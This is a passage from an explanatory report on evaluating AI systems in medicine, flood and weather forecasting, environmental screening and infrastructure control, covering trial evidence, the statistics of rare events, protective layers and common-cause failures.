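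Results in everyday use have been weaker. When Zhou's hospital tried such a system for three months, the rates were 40.1 percent with it and 41.8 percent without it, and the unit did not keep it. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics and measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. With the software, that share rose from 31.9 to 39.5 percent among the inexperienced doctors but did not change significantly among the experienced ones (28.3 percent before and 26.7 percent with it).

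Pedersen and colleagues suggest that experienced doctors may have been less willing to rely on the tool. Some doctors disliked its sound signal, and false markings can be tiring. A retrospective test on stored videos would not reveal these problems of design and habit. The large benefit in formal trials may also depend on participants being keen to use the software. If so, a hospital with reluctant staff should expect a smaller benefit.

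### Losing the skill

Staff may also get worse at working without a system once they are used to it. This matters when the software fails or a doctor moves to a clinic that does not have it. Zhou summarises the study that brought the question to wide attention, by Budzyń and colleagues in 2025. Four Polish centres began using detection software in some of their colonoscopies in late 2021. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after. The nineteen doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found an adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 percent of 648 after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

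The study was not randomised, and Zhou lists several other explanations. The patients differed somewhat between the two periods, and the researchers could adjust only for differences they had recorded. They did not report inspection time, which strongly affects what doctors find in the bowel. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, so the loss may have consisted mostly of less dangerous growths.

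The Norwegian trial was prospective and had a third phase, after the clinics had removed the software. Across 5,013 colonoscopies there was no significant loss of skill. The experienced doctors found polyps in 27.2 percent of examinations in the last phase, compared with 28.3 percent in the first. Six of the 13 doctors got worse, five improved and two stayed the same.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a temporary effect may have worn off among the Norwegian doctors, who had stopped using AI, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it in their other examinations. The Norwegian estimate is also imprecise. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a reduction of up to 24 percent in the odds of finding a polyp, which would mean a fall from 28.3 to about 23 percent of examinations. The Norwegian study therefore doesn't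 rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. Loss of skill is a plausible hazard of unknown size, and a hospital can watch for it cheaply by having staff do some examinations without the software and recording what they find.

If the effect is real, it could also make trials overstate the software's benefit. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 28 percent of patients before they have ever used AI. After a few months of using it, they find them in 28 percent with it and 22 percent without it. A trial that starts at that point would show a gain of six percentage points, although doctors using AI find adenomas in no more patients than they did before. Budzyń and colleagues raised this possibility. Zhou thinks it is difficult to support without checking each trial's design to see whether the doctors in the comparison group had used AI. New trials could settle the question by measuring detection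 rates before any of the doctors have used the software.

### Doctors with a language model

Language models give advice in sentences, and checking a sentence about a diagnosis takes much more thought than looking at a box on a video. Sánchez searched the literature in July and August 2026 for randomised trials of doctors using AI for open-ended diagnosis and found one, by Goh and colleagues. The review had a single author and excluded preprints, so there may be others. In the trial, fifty doctors in internal, family and emergency medicine worked through up to six complex written cases. Half, chosen at random, could use OpenAI's GPT-4 in addition to their usual reference sources. Experts scored the doctors' reasoning without knowing which doctors had used the model.

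| | Median score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with usual sources | 74% |
| Doctors with usual sources and GPT-4 | 76% |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% |

The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors with their usual sources (95 percent confidence interval 2 to 30). Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 points higher than those without it after adjustment (interval −4 to 8), which is consistent with a modest benefit but not a large one. Anyone who had tested the model and the doctors separately would have expected them to score at least 92 percent together. Goh and colleagues suggest that the doctors asked poor questions, held on to their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it, but they did not test these explanations.

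GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current models are far stronger, so the 92 percent is out of date as a measure of what models can do. The finding about the doctors is less affected, because a better answer does not help a patient whose doctor rejects it. Doctors could also trust a stronger model more and follow it more often, which would help when it is right and do harm when it is wrong. The trial does not show which effect would be larger. It also used written cases, so it gives no direct evidence about patients.

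### Examining a device like a doctor

In its discussion paper on generative devices, the FDA says it is considering a "competency-based" assessment to address these difficulties. The approach is modelled on the licensing of doctors, who pass examinations, practise under supervision and face further checks later. The extent of the assessment would depend on a device's place on the two risk axes. The FDA would assess the finished product as users encounter it, since prompts, safeguards and the interface can all change what a model does.

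The first part is benchmarking, or testing the device on fixed, reusable sets of cases. The law firm WSGR describes three areas in which every device would be tested: safety, clinical proficiency, and whether its abilities hold up across different conditions. Devices that carry out tasks on their own would be tested in further areas. According to Innolitics, the safety tests would cover whether a device recognises an emergency as a conversation develops and whether it reassures people too readily. Refusing too much would also count as a failure. Other tests would repeat or rephrase a question to see whether the answer stays the same.

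Clinical confirmation follows, because benchmarks may miss what happens with real users. The FDA lists five methods in order of increasing rigour:

1. Retrospective evaluation on real patients' data.
2. Shadow deployment, which is its name for a silent trial.
3. Conversations with actors trained to play patients.
4. Review of real cases by clinicians.
5. A prospective study, in some cases a randomised trial.

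The FDA has not decided how many cases each method needs or what standard the device has to match. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* reports that the standard might be the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or the performance of a median clinician. The choice could decide whether a device passes. If a chatbot gives the right advice in 85 percent of cases, the median clinician in 80 percent and the panel in 95 percent, the chatbot meets only the median-clinician standard. WSGR adds that the FDA is asking whether to compare some devices with the care people would otherwise get, which may be a long wait for a specialist or no care at all. The FDA says it may make more sense for some uses to assess the person and the device as a team.

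The analogy with doctors is weak in one respect, because a model's abilities may not go together the way a person's do. Examiners can license a doctor to handle thousands of situations after asking a few hundred questions because someone who can explain a rare drug interaction can almost certainly also tell that a patient is frightened, or that two test results belong to different people. Examiners do not need to check. A model may explain the interaction perfectly and miss the other two. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025) finds no compelling reason to assume that medical examinations serve the same purpose for models as for people, and notes that 60 percent of studies of medical language models rely on benchmarks built from such examinations. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) similarly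 argues that a test score gets its meaning from the population on which the test was calibrated, which does not include models.

According to Innolitics, the FDA replies that nobody tests clinicians on every situation they might meet either. That is a fair answer to a demand for exhaustive testing, but it does not address whether good answers on the tested cases predict good answers on the others. Clinical confirmation is a better reply because it evaluates the device in actual use, without relying on test results to predict how it will perform there. But the FDA says that not every device would need a prospective study, so a manufacturer may be able to stop at the lower steps. A device could then reach patients after passing benchmarks and a retrospective evaluation, before anyone had watched a patient use it.

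Researchers could test the objection by comparing a range of models' benchmark scores with their performance in hospitals, to see whether the better-scoring models also do better there. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* proposes something close to this, tying each benchmark to explicit claims that hospital systems then check. Until someone has run such a test for a given benchmark, a pass mark on it justifies little more than going on to a silent trial.

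## Environmental forecasts and warnings

A large hospital can test a sepsis alert on hundreds of cases within months, but a town may wait decades for one serious flood to test its warning system. A randomised trial of flood warnings would have too few floods to compare, and it would be hard to justify withholding a warning from people in danger. A single missed warning can also endanger everyone along a river. *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds* (Nearing, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that early warnings cut flood deaths by up to 43 percent and economic losses by 35 to 50 percent.

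Assessors rely mostly on hindcasts, in which they run a model on the weather of past years and compare its output with what happened. A hindcast can test a model only on events in the record.

### What a 40-year record contains

Hydrologists describe a flood by its return period. A 100-year flood is one that a river has a 1 percent chance of reaching or exceeding in any given year. The chance that a record of *n* years contains at least one *T*-year flood is

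1 − (1 − 1/T)ⁿ.

A 40-year record has a 33 percent chance of including at least one 100-year flood and about a 4 percent chance of including at least one 1,000-year flood. A warning system can therefore have a perfect 40-year record without having been tested on the kind of flood that worries the town most.

One flood provides little evidence of a system's reliability. To show that a system misses fewer than one in ten 100-year floods, an assessor using the 3/n rule needs about 30 such floods without a miss, which would take about 3,000 years at a single site.

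Pooling data from many sites makes up for some of this. Nearing and colleagues tested a Google river-flood model with data from 5,680 gauges, covering a total of 152,259 years. We would expect a record of that length to include about 1,520 floods of the 100-year size and about 150 of the 1,000-year size. If a system caught all 1,520, the upper limit on its miss rate would be 0.2 percent.

That limit applies to a particular town only if the system misses floods there about as often as it does elsewhere. This may be false if the town's river is fed by a glacier and most of the others by rain. The calculation also treats the floods as independent, although one storm can flood many rivers. If each storm floods 50 gauges on average, the 1,520 floods come from only about 30 storms, and the upper limit rises back to 10 percent.

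Short records also make it hard to estimate the size of a 100-year flood. The gauges in Google's data have an average of 27 years of records each, so hydrologists have to extrapolate from smaller floods. *Hapi* (2026) presents a learned flood model for the United States and takes its flood levels from a 44-year record, so its 500-year level requires extrapolating to about 11 times the length of the record. The typical location had at most two floods above the 200-year or 500-year level in the test period. The best one-day-ahead forecast of these floods came from assuming that the river would stay as it was. With so few events, the ranking of the forecasting methods may be largely due to chance.

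### Record heat, cold and wind

Weather models are easier to test on extremes, because a local record is broken somewhere in the world almost every day. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, used ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather on which most learned models train. They found the record values for each month and land grid cell from 1979 to 2017, then collected every case in 2018 and 2020 that broke them. The year 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. The heat records make up fewer than one in 1,000 of that year's cases, so they barely affect an average score. They also come from far fewer separate events, since one heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells.

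Zhang and colleagues compared three learned models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi) with HRES, a physics-based forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The learned models were mostly more accurate across all weather, but HRES had smaller errors for record-breaking heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time. The learned models forecast too few records, and the further an event exceeded the old record, the more they underestimated it. They also tended to err on the same events, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

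Six months later, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argued in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that much of this gap came from how the models were compared. The learned models in the earlier study give a single forecast and were trained to minimise squared error, so they predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the record is 38 degrees and tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 34 or 40. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 37, which is below the record despite the even chance of breaking it. HRES simulates one possible course of the weather, so it can forecast 40.

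Wessel and colleagues compared ensembles, sets of 50 or more forecasts that show a range of possible outcomes. They tested two learned ensembles, GenCast and WeatherNext 2, against ECMWF's physics-based ensemble in forecasting heat over land in 2022. They also tested the physics-based ensemble after a standard statistical correction based on its past errors.

| | Physics-based | Physics-based, corrected | GenCast | WeatherNext 2 |
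|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in forecasting whether a record falls, three days ahead | Baseline | 14% | 21% | 24% |
| Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |
| Records observed for each one forecast, three days ahead | 1.48 | 0.72 | About 0.95 | 0.97 |

For heat, the newer models reverse the earlier result. Much of the physics-based ensemble's weakness came from forecasts that were too close together. The correction fixed most of this problem, but the corrected ensemble then predicted too many heat records. The study covers only one year and does not test the earlier findings on cold or wind. Wessel and colleagues also acknowledge that it does not show that learned models can extrapolate without limit.

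The ranking also depends on which dataset is used to check the forecasts, much as the sepsis results depended on the definition of sepsis. ERA5 contains 622,799 heat records for 2022 and ECMWF's own analysis contains 795,818, but only 317,268 are in both. The results in the table use ECMWF's analysis. The two learned ensembles lost most of their lead when they were checked against ERA5, and three days ahead they were worse than the physics-based ensemble at forecasting whether a record would be broken.

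The learned ensembles again did better against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, but 50 to 52 percent of the station records were still hotter than every forecast in those ensembles, compared with 62 to 63 percent for the physics-based one. Some of these misses are probably because each forecast averages out local hot spots over a grid cell about 28 kilometres wide. A city that prepared for the hottest forecast in the learned ensembles might still have been warned of extreme heat, but in about half of these cases it would have expected too low a temperature.

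### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Meteorologists use the term "gray swan" for an extreme event that is physically possible but absent from the record. *Assessing Catastrophes* attributes the definition to research on tropical cyclones. Cyclones also provide the most direct test of whether a learned model can forecast such an event. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained one version of the model FourCastNet on all the weather from 1979 to 2015 and another on the same data with the samples containing cyclones of roughly Category 3 to 5 removed. They tested both on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

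The version trained without strong cyclones forecast ordinary weather and the paths of storms about as well as the other version, so a test on average weather would not have revealed that it could not forecast Category 5 intensity. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, it predicted that the storm would weaken at first and then strengthen again to about Category 3, with no sign that the forecast was unreliable. A third version, trained with as many samples removed at random but the strong cyclones kept, did well, so the smaller amount of data did not cause the failure.

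The model did better when the researchers removed strong cyclones from only one ocean basin. It then had some skill at forecasting Category 5 storms there, apparently because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for the rain that flooded Dubai in April 2024. Rainfall averaged 60 millimetres in 12 hours over a box 100 kilometres wide, compared with a maximum of 33 millimetres in the training data for that area. Five days ahead, GraphCast and another learned model, AIFS, forecast more than 50 millimetres, while FuXi forecast less than 33.

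The training data included storms of the same type elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere that brought as much rain or more. The researchers call learning from these distant storms "translocation", and they found no evidence that the models had extrapolated from weaker storms near Dubai. They did not retrain the models from scratch without the distant storms, which would have been the clearest test.

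These results suggest that pooling data from elsewhere can help when the same physical process is at work, but that a similar measurement is not enough. The FourCastNet version trained without strong tropical cyclones was trained on many storms outside the tropics with equally low air pressure, and they did not help. An assessor can ask whether the training data include a comparable event of the same kind anywhere in the world. If they don't, good scores on weaker events are poor evidence that the system can forecast stronger ones.

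*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) gives more reason for hope about going beyond the training data. It describes a model that generates possible rainstorms. Its developers withheld the 96 most extreme storm periods from training, including Hurricane Harvey, and the model still produced storms in that range when they set it to generate extreme ones. Such storms could help test a flood warning system, but generating them is easier than correctly estimating how likely they are.

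Newer cyclone models are much better than earlier ones. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, on storms from 2025. It predicted storm location better than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90 percent of the 41 storms they could compare, but it tended to underestimate peak winds.

*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) addressed the wind problem by adding records of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones to the training data. Five days ahead, the resulting model, WeatherNext Cyclones, misplaced storms by 230 kilometres on average, compared with 370 for ECMWF's ensemble. Three days ahead, its error in wind speed was 3.75 knots smaller than that of a specialised physics-based model. It was also better than the leading operational models at predicting when a storm would strengthen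 by at least 30 knots within a day. Its score, calculated by dividing correct warnings by the total of correct warnings, false alarms and misses, reached up to 0.5, which still means one error for every correct warning, while theirs stayed just below 0.3. Since the training data included strong cyclones, the study doesn't show how the model would handle a storm stronger than all of them.

Learned models are also fast enough to produce 1,000 forecasts instead of the usual 50. If a town has a 1 percent chance of destructive wind, there is about a 61 percent chance that none of the 50 forecasts will show it, but a set of 1,000 will almost always include some that do. This matters most to people who would act on a small probability because being caught unprepared would do them so much harm.

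### Floods on rivers without gauges

Most rivers have no gauge, so nobody can adjust a flood model to their past flow. Nearing and colleagues tested Google's model on this problem by dividing the gauges into ten groups and predicting the flow at each group with a model trained on the others. They also kept the test years out of the training data. They compared the results with those of the Global Flood Awareness System (GloFAS), a European service that uses a conventional river model. The comparison gave GloFAS an advantage, because its developers had already adjusted it to some of the test gauges.

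For each gauge, they calculated the F1 score, which combines the share of floods predicted with the share of predictions that were correct. The table compares same-day estimates.

| Return period | Google's model better | Equal | GloFAS better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 64% of gauges | 1% | 35% |
| 2 years | 70% | 3% | 27% |
| 5 years | 60% | 13% | 27% |
| 10 years | 49% | 27% | 24% |

Ties become more common for larger floods, probably because a gauge with 27 years of data has recorded only two or three 10-year floods. For floods with return periods of up to five years, Google's forecasts five days ahead were about as reliable as GloFAS's same-day estimates. That could give people several more days to prepare.

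Both models' scores are low. For 5-year floods, the average F1 for Google's model ranged from 0.21 in South America to 0.46 in the Southwest Pacific, and for GloFAS from 0.15 in South America to 0.32 in Europe. If a system with an F1 of 0.21 gave as many false alarms as it missed floods, it would predict 21 of every 100 floods, miss 79 and give 79 false alarms. With an F1 of 0.15, it would miss 85 and give 85 false alarms.

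These counts depend on the researchers' definition of a correct prediction, which required the predicted and observed flows to cross their own 5-year levels within two days of each other. A forecast just below the level counts as a miss, although it might have led officials to act. A model that always predicted half the true flow could score perfectly, because its 5-year level would also be half as high. Such a model could still trigger an alert at the right time, but it would mislead anyone who used its predicted flows to work out which streets would flood.

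*When are AI models ready for deployment?* (2026), a critique in the *Journal of Hydrology X*, reports that the model's false-positive and false-negative rates are both above 90 percent, and warns that the model could mislead people who rely on it for evacuation decisions. If those rates mean that more than 90 percent of alerts were false and more than 90 percent of floods were missed, F1 would be below 0.1, less than half the lowest continental average for 5-year floods in the original study. A difference that large may come from the rule for matching floods to predictions, so a warning agency should choose the rule that fits its own decisions and recalculate the scores.

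Google has since released a second version. According to PreventionWeb, it extends reliable forecasts by six days on rivers with gauges but by only one day on rivers without them. Poorer countries tend to have less river data, so the improvement is smallest where forecasts are hardest to get.

ECMWF has built a learned model, AIFL, which gives few false alarms but misses many of the rarest floods. ECMWF's *AIFL* page reports no false alarms for any return period up to 50 years, while the research paper, *AIFL* (2026), reports that up to 15 percent of alerts were false for floods with return periods of up to five years, and none for rarer floods. Finding no false alarms can mean little if there were few alerts. If a system gave three alerts for 50-year floods and all were correct, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its share of false alarms would still be 63 percent.

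In cities, there may be no gauge to check a flash-flood forecast against. Google checks its model against news reports instead, so a correct warning of a flood that no news outlet covered counts as a false alarm. Google Research's *Protecting cities with AI-driven flash flood forecasting* describes a manual check in which many apparent false alarms turned out to be real floods. A flood that the model did not predict and the press did not report would not be counted as a miss, just as untreated sepsis is missing from hospital labels.

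### When rare floods cause most of the damage

Nearing and colleagues stopped at 10-year floods because larger ones are too rare to score at most gauges. But the larger ones may cause most of the damage, as in this invented town:

| Flood | Chance per year | Damage | Share of the mean annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-year | 10% | $10 million | $1 million |
| 100-year | 1% | $200 million | $2 million |
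| 1,000-year | 0.1% | $4 billion | $4 million |

The mean annual loss is $7 million, but the town's records are unlikely to show that average. A 40-year record with four 10-year floods and nothing larger averages $1 million a year. Adding one 100-year flood raises the average to $6 million, while adding one 1,000-year flood instead raises it to $101 million. The chance that the record contains neither of the larger floods is about 64 percent.

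Statisticians call such losses heavy-tailed. Here each flood is ten times rarer than the one before and does twenty times the damage, so it adds twice as much to the mean. A 10,000-year flood on the same pattern would do $80 billion of damage and add another $8 million a year, more than all the others together. The mean would be infinite if this pattern continued forever. The damage cannot exceed what the town has to lose, but the mean still depends heavily on floods that nobody has observed.

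A test on common floods can therefore favour the wrong system. Suppose a warning reduces damage by 40 percent, and a new model predicts 90 percent of 10-year floods where the old one predicted 70 percent. This saves the town an average of $80,000 a year. If the new model also predicts only 50 percent of 1,000-year floods instead of 70 percent, the additional missed floods cost the town an average of $320,000 a year. A 40-year hindcast would probably show only the improvement on 10-year floods.

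The mean also does not show whether losses happen at the same time. Suppose 1,000 towns use the same model and each has a 1 percent chance per year of a serious flood that the model misses, so that the expected number of missed floods is ten a year. If the misses are independent, there will be between about 4 and 16 in most years, which national emergency services may be able to handle. If a single type of storm causes all of them, there may be none for 99 years and then 1,000 at once. An assessor should report the loss in a very bad year alongside the mean, and identify which storms could make the model fail in many places at once.

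### Arsenic in well water

When a flood arrives without warning, everyone knows that the forecast failed, but some environmental errors do harm so slowly that nobody ever connects the harm to the error. Suppose a county uses a model to predict from local geology which private wells contain too much arsenic, and tells the owners of the other wells that they need not test. Arsenic in drinking water has no taste or smell, and years of exposure can cause cancer decades later, so people whose wells the model wrongly cleared might never learn why they became ill.

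The county cannot judge the model by counting cancers. In an invented example, 10,000 people drink from wells that the model wrongly cleared, and their lifetime risk of cancer rises from 40 to 40.2 percent. This adds 20 cases to about 4,000, a total that typically varies by about 50 by chance. To detect this increase, researchers would need to follow about 940,000 people in each group for life, according to the formula for trial size. Patients' records would not show which cases the water caused.

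The assessor has to measure exposure. The county can test a random sample of the wells that the model cleared. If 300 tests find no excess arsenic, the upper limit on the share of wrongly cleared wells is 1 percent. If the model cleared 50,000 wells and each serves three people, up to 1,500 people could be exposed.

Estimating illness from exposure requires evidence from other populations, which adds uncertainty. If studies put the lifetime cancer risk from such water between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, the expected number of extra cancers among the 1,500 people would be between 1.5 and 15. Testing 3,000 wells without finding excess arsenic would reduce both figures to a tenth, but the higher would still be ten times the lower. Reducing that ratio would require better evidence of how much arsenic at that dose raises cancer risk.

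The length of exposure matters as much as the error rate, because a wrongly cleared well does harm every day until someone tests it. If the harm is proportional to the length of exposure, testing every cleared well within five years would prevent at least 90 percent of the harm from drinking the water for 50 years. The county has to schedule these tests in advance, because illness will not prompt them in time.

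Software that predicts whether a new chemical is toxic is harder to check, because measuring the water cannot show whether the prediction is right. A developer can send a random sample of the chemicals the software clears for laboratory tests on cells or animals. The results can be used to estimate an upper limit on how often the software's predictions for cleared chemicals differ from the test results, but the tests may miss an effect that takes 30 years to develop in people.

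## Power, water and other infrastructure

Software that runs pumps or power lines can change the system it measures, whereas a wrong flood forecast does not change the river. An error in one place can also cut off customers far away. How much time people have to step in depends on how directly the software controls the equipment.

### Forecasting, advising and controlling

Engineers use the term operational technology for computers that monitor or move physical equipment. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US cybersecurity agency CISA with other US agencies and those of six allied countries, arranges uses of AI by their distance from that equipment. This section divides them into only three groups.

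Forecasting is the use furthest removed from direct control of equipment. Utilities already use deep learning to forecast demand and weather, according to Utility Dive, and ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, describes such forecasts in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). If the forecast for tomorrow's demand is too low, operators may have hours to notice and start another power station.

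Systems that advise people are closer to use. Choi's *Control Room of the Future* presents a US national laboratory's tools for grid operators, including an AI model that runs on site and helps them deal with alarms. Software can also advise on which equipment to inspect. T&D World (2025) reports that Southern California Edison's AWARE system looks for small distortions in the electrical waveform that may be signs of stressed equipment. A crew could then check the equipment before it fails.

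In direct control, the software acts without waiting for an operator. CISA reports that some programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that switch pumps and valves, now run pre-trained models to balance loads or keep a process in a known safe state. Problems in systems that directly influence control can escalate before operators know about them.

Software can affect the safety of equipment it isn't connected to, such as a nuclear reactor. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), by the Canadian, British and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), gives the example of an AI system that recommends less maintenance on a power station's turbine. The turbine then stops unexpectedly more often, and each stop can force the reactor to shut down. If forced shutdowns rise from one a year to three, and the shutdown system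 fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed, the expected rate of failed shutdowns rises from one in 1,000 years to one in about 330.

### How a fault spreads

When a power line fails, the electricity it carried shifts almost at once to the remaining lines. This can start a cascading failure, in which protective equipment disconnects an overloaded line to prevent damage and the others have to carry even more.

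Suppose a town has three identical power lines, each able to carry 100 megawatts (MW). The operators try to keep demand below 200 MW so that two lines can supply the town if the third fails. On two days, the model's demand forecast is 30 MW too low.

| | Mild day | Hot day |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast demand | 120 MW | 180 MW |
| Actual demand | 150 MW | 210 MW |
| Load on each of three lines | 50 MW | 70 MW |
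| Load on each of two lines, if one fails | 75 MW | 105 MW |
| Result if one line fails | Supply continues | The other two overload and disconnect |

The two errors are the same size and count equally in the model's average error. The one on the mild day is harmless, but after the one on the hot day, a single broken line would black out the town. If no line fails, nobody may notice how close the town came to a blackout.

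An assessor has to consider the model's errors together with the state of the network. One way is to feed past forecast errors into a simulation of the grid and remove each power line in turn. The assessor can start with the days that had the least spare capacity, because there are too few of them to affect the model's average error much.

Software can also connect parts of a network that used to behave independently. CISA says unreliable AI could raise the risk of cascading failure through "tighter coupling of actions". One home battery charging at 5 kW is no threat to a grid, but if 50,000 of them follow the same price forecast and start charging in the same minute, demand jumps by 250 MW.

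### A protective layer that ignores the model

Engineers usually add an independent protective layer that keeps the plant within safe limits even if the controller is wrong. ISA (2024), a society of automation engineers, gives the example of a pressure vessel. A sensor measures the pressure, a separate safety controller checks it against a fixed rule, and a valve shuts the process down if necessary.

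A waterworks could protect its learned chlorine controller in the same way, with a second chlorine sensor and a simple switch that stops the dosing pump above a set concentration. Engineers can test the switch thoroughly because it has only one threshold and two positions, while the model may have billions of possible inputs. According to CNSC, ONR and NRC, when conventional systems enforce limits, people can trust the wider design instead of the AI component.

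Choosing the limits is difficult. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which reproduces the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, warns that simple limits can restrict a model so much that it merely imitates the limiter, leaving no reason to have the model.

A limit on the model's commands may also act too late, because physical systems take time to respond. Suppose a water tank overflows at 300 centimetres, the level rises by 4 centimetres a minute, and the inlet valve takes five minutes to close. A safety layer that waits until the tank is full will flood the site. To be sure of preventing this, it has to start closing the valve at 280 centimetres, even if there is a good reason to let the level go higher. The technical report describes mathematical methods for setting such boundaries in more complicated systems, and notes that the resulting boundaries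 are typically conservative.

Some systems have no obvious safe state. Closing a valve may make a pressure vessel safe, but stopping the chlorine pump for long leaves microbes alive in the drinking water, so the waterworks also needs a backup supply of chlorine at a fixed dose. On the grid, a protective device can make things worse for other users. In the hot-day example, the protection on both remaining lines worked as designed, and the town still lost power. The grid needs another layer of protection that monitors the whole network, for instance one that disconnects a few districts early to keep the power on in the rest.

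### Two protections that fail together

Suppose the waterworks has two chlorine shut-offs, each of which fails once in 1,000 demands. If they fail independently, both fail on

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 1,000,000 demands.

But if the second fails in 1 percent of the cases where the first has failed, both fail on

1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1 in 100,000 demands,

which is ten times as often. Each shut-off still fails only once in 1,000 demands overall, so separate tests of the two would not reveal the problem.

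| Share of the first one's failures in which the second also fails | Both fail |
|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 |

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several protections fail for the same reason. Two shut-offs, for example, may share a power supply or use the same make of sensor that clogs in hard water. One technician may have set both to the wrong limit. Separate power supplies, different types of sensor and different maintenance crews help, but nobody can list every shared cause.

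Measuring the overlap takes as much testing as measuring how often both shut-offs fail together. By the 3/n rule, the waterworks could claim an overlap of at most 1 percent only if the first shut-off failed 300 times and the second worked every time, which would take about 300,000 demands. Testing both on 300,000 demands without a joint failure would directly establish the same limit on joint failures, one in 100,000.

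### Why separate software versions may share faults

Redundancy works well against hardware wearing out, because engineers can put duplicate parts in separate housings with separate power supplies. Software engineers hoped to get the same benefit by having separate teams write versions of a program that vote on each answer. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli (1991) objected that programming errors come from faulty human reasoning, and no physical barrier stops two teams from making the same mistake.

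They considered three versions that each fail once in a million runs. The system fails if at least two are wrong at the same time. There are three possible pairs, so if the versions are independent, the probability is about

3 × (10⁻⁶)² = 3 × 10⁻¹² per run.

At one run a second, this gives about one failure in 100 million hours. Without independence, the probability of failure in an hour could be anything from zero to about one in 100. The claim therefore depends almost entirely on assuming independence.

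Testing cannot show whether versions fail independently when failures are this rare. In another of their examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and independence would put the system's failure rate at about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ an hour. Suppose the true rate of joint failures is 10⁻⁷ an hour. A test lasting 100 years would have a 92 percent chance of showing no joint failures, and a tester might well conclude that the versions are independent. The system would then fail over 300 times as often as the tester believed.

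Measuring joint failures directly would take impossibly long. A joint failure of any two versions is a failure of the system, so the tester would have to show that joint failures are at least as rare as the target for the whole system, which requires the same long test that redundancy was supposed to avoid. No experiment of practical length can prove independence in software that hardly ever fails, though one can disprove it in software that fails fairly often.

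John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether different versions of a program fail independently, in an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe. They gave a million inputs to each of 27 versions. The average version failed on 7 inputs in 10,000, so two typical versions would fail together on about one input in two million if their failures were independent. Joint failures were much more common than that, and the experimenters rejected independence at the 99 percent confidence level. Critics disputed the experiment, but other researchers reached the same conclusion. A second version can still help, but nobody can say how much at the failure rates that matter most.

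The argument seems to apply even more strongly to learned models, because their faults come partly from their data and separate teams often use the same data. The technical report nevertheless says that independently trained models are unlikely to make errors on the same test cases.

Suppose two models look for failing transformers, and both learned from the same ten years of records, which contain no day above 42 degrees. Each misses one fault in 1,000, and half of those missed faults occur on hotter days, when both models fail. Adding the second model then only halves the number of missed faults, to about one in 2,000. An operator who assumed that the models fail independently would expect the pair to miss one in a million. Some learned weather models have underestimated the same record-breaking events, which suggests that such shared blind spots are real.

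The technical report recommends more variety than separate training alone provides, including different training data, labelling rules, teams and sensors. It also suggests using simulation to show that redundant networks have no common-cause failures. A simulation can find shared faults, but it may omit the same hot days that are missing from the records. A thermal switch that disconnects the transformer at a fixed temperature uses neither the records nor a model, so it probably shares fewer faults with the two models than they share with each other.

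### What the standards and regulators say

The current edition of IEC 61508, the standard that defines the safety integrity levels, dates from 2010. According to Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, the standard recommends against AI above level 1, the least demanding level, and makes no recommendation for or against it at level 1. This guidance covers AI that corrects faults, so it is a poor guide to a learned controller.

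ISO/IEC TR 5469 fills some of the gap by sorting AI components into three classes:

- Class I: engineers can develop and review the component under existing safety standards. A simple formula whose parameters they set by hand may qualify.
- Class II: existing standards are not enough, but extra methods of design and testing can make up the difference.
- Class III: no known methods reduce the risk enough.

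Deep learning models usually belong in class II or III. The report also grades how the component is used, from level A, where it is part of the safety system, to level D, where it is separated well enough that it can't affect the safety function. At level D, engineers can apply existing safety concepts whatever the class. A class III model could therefore propose chlorine doses if the protective layer is separate. The turbine software would be at level C, because it changes how often the safety system has to act.

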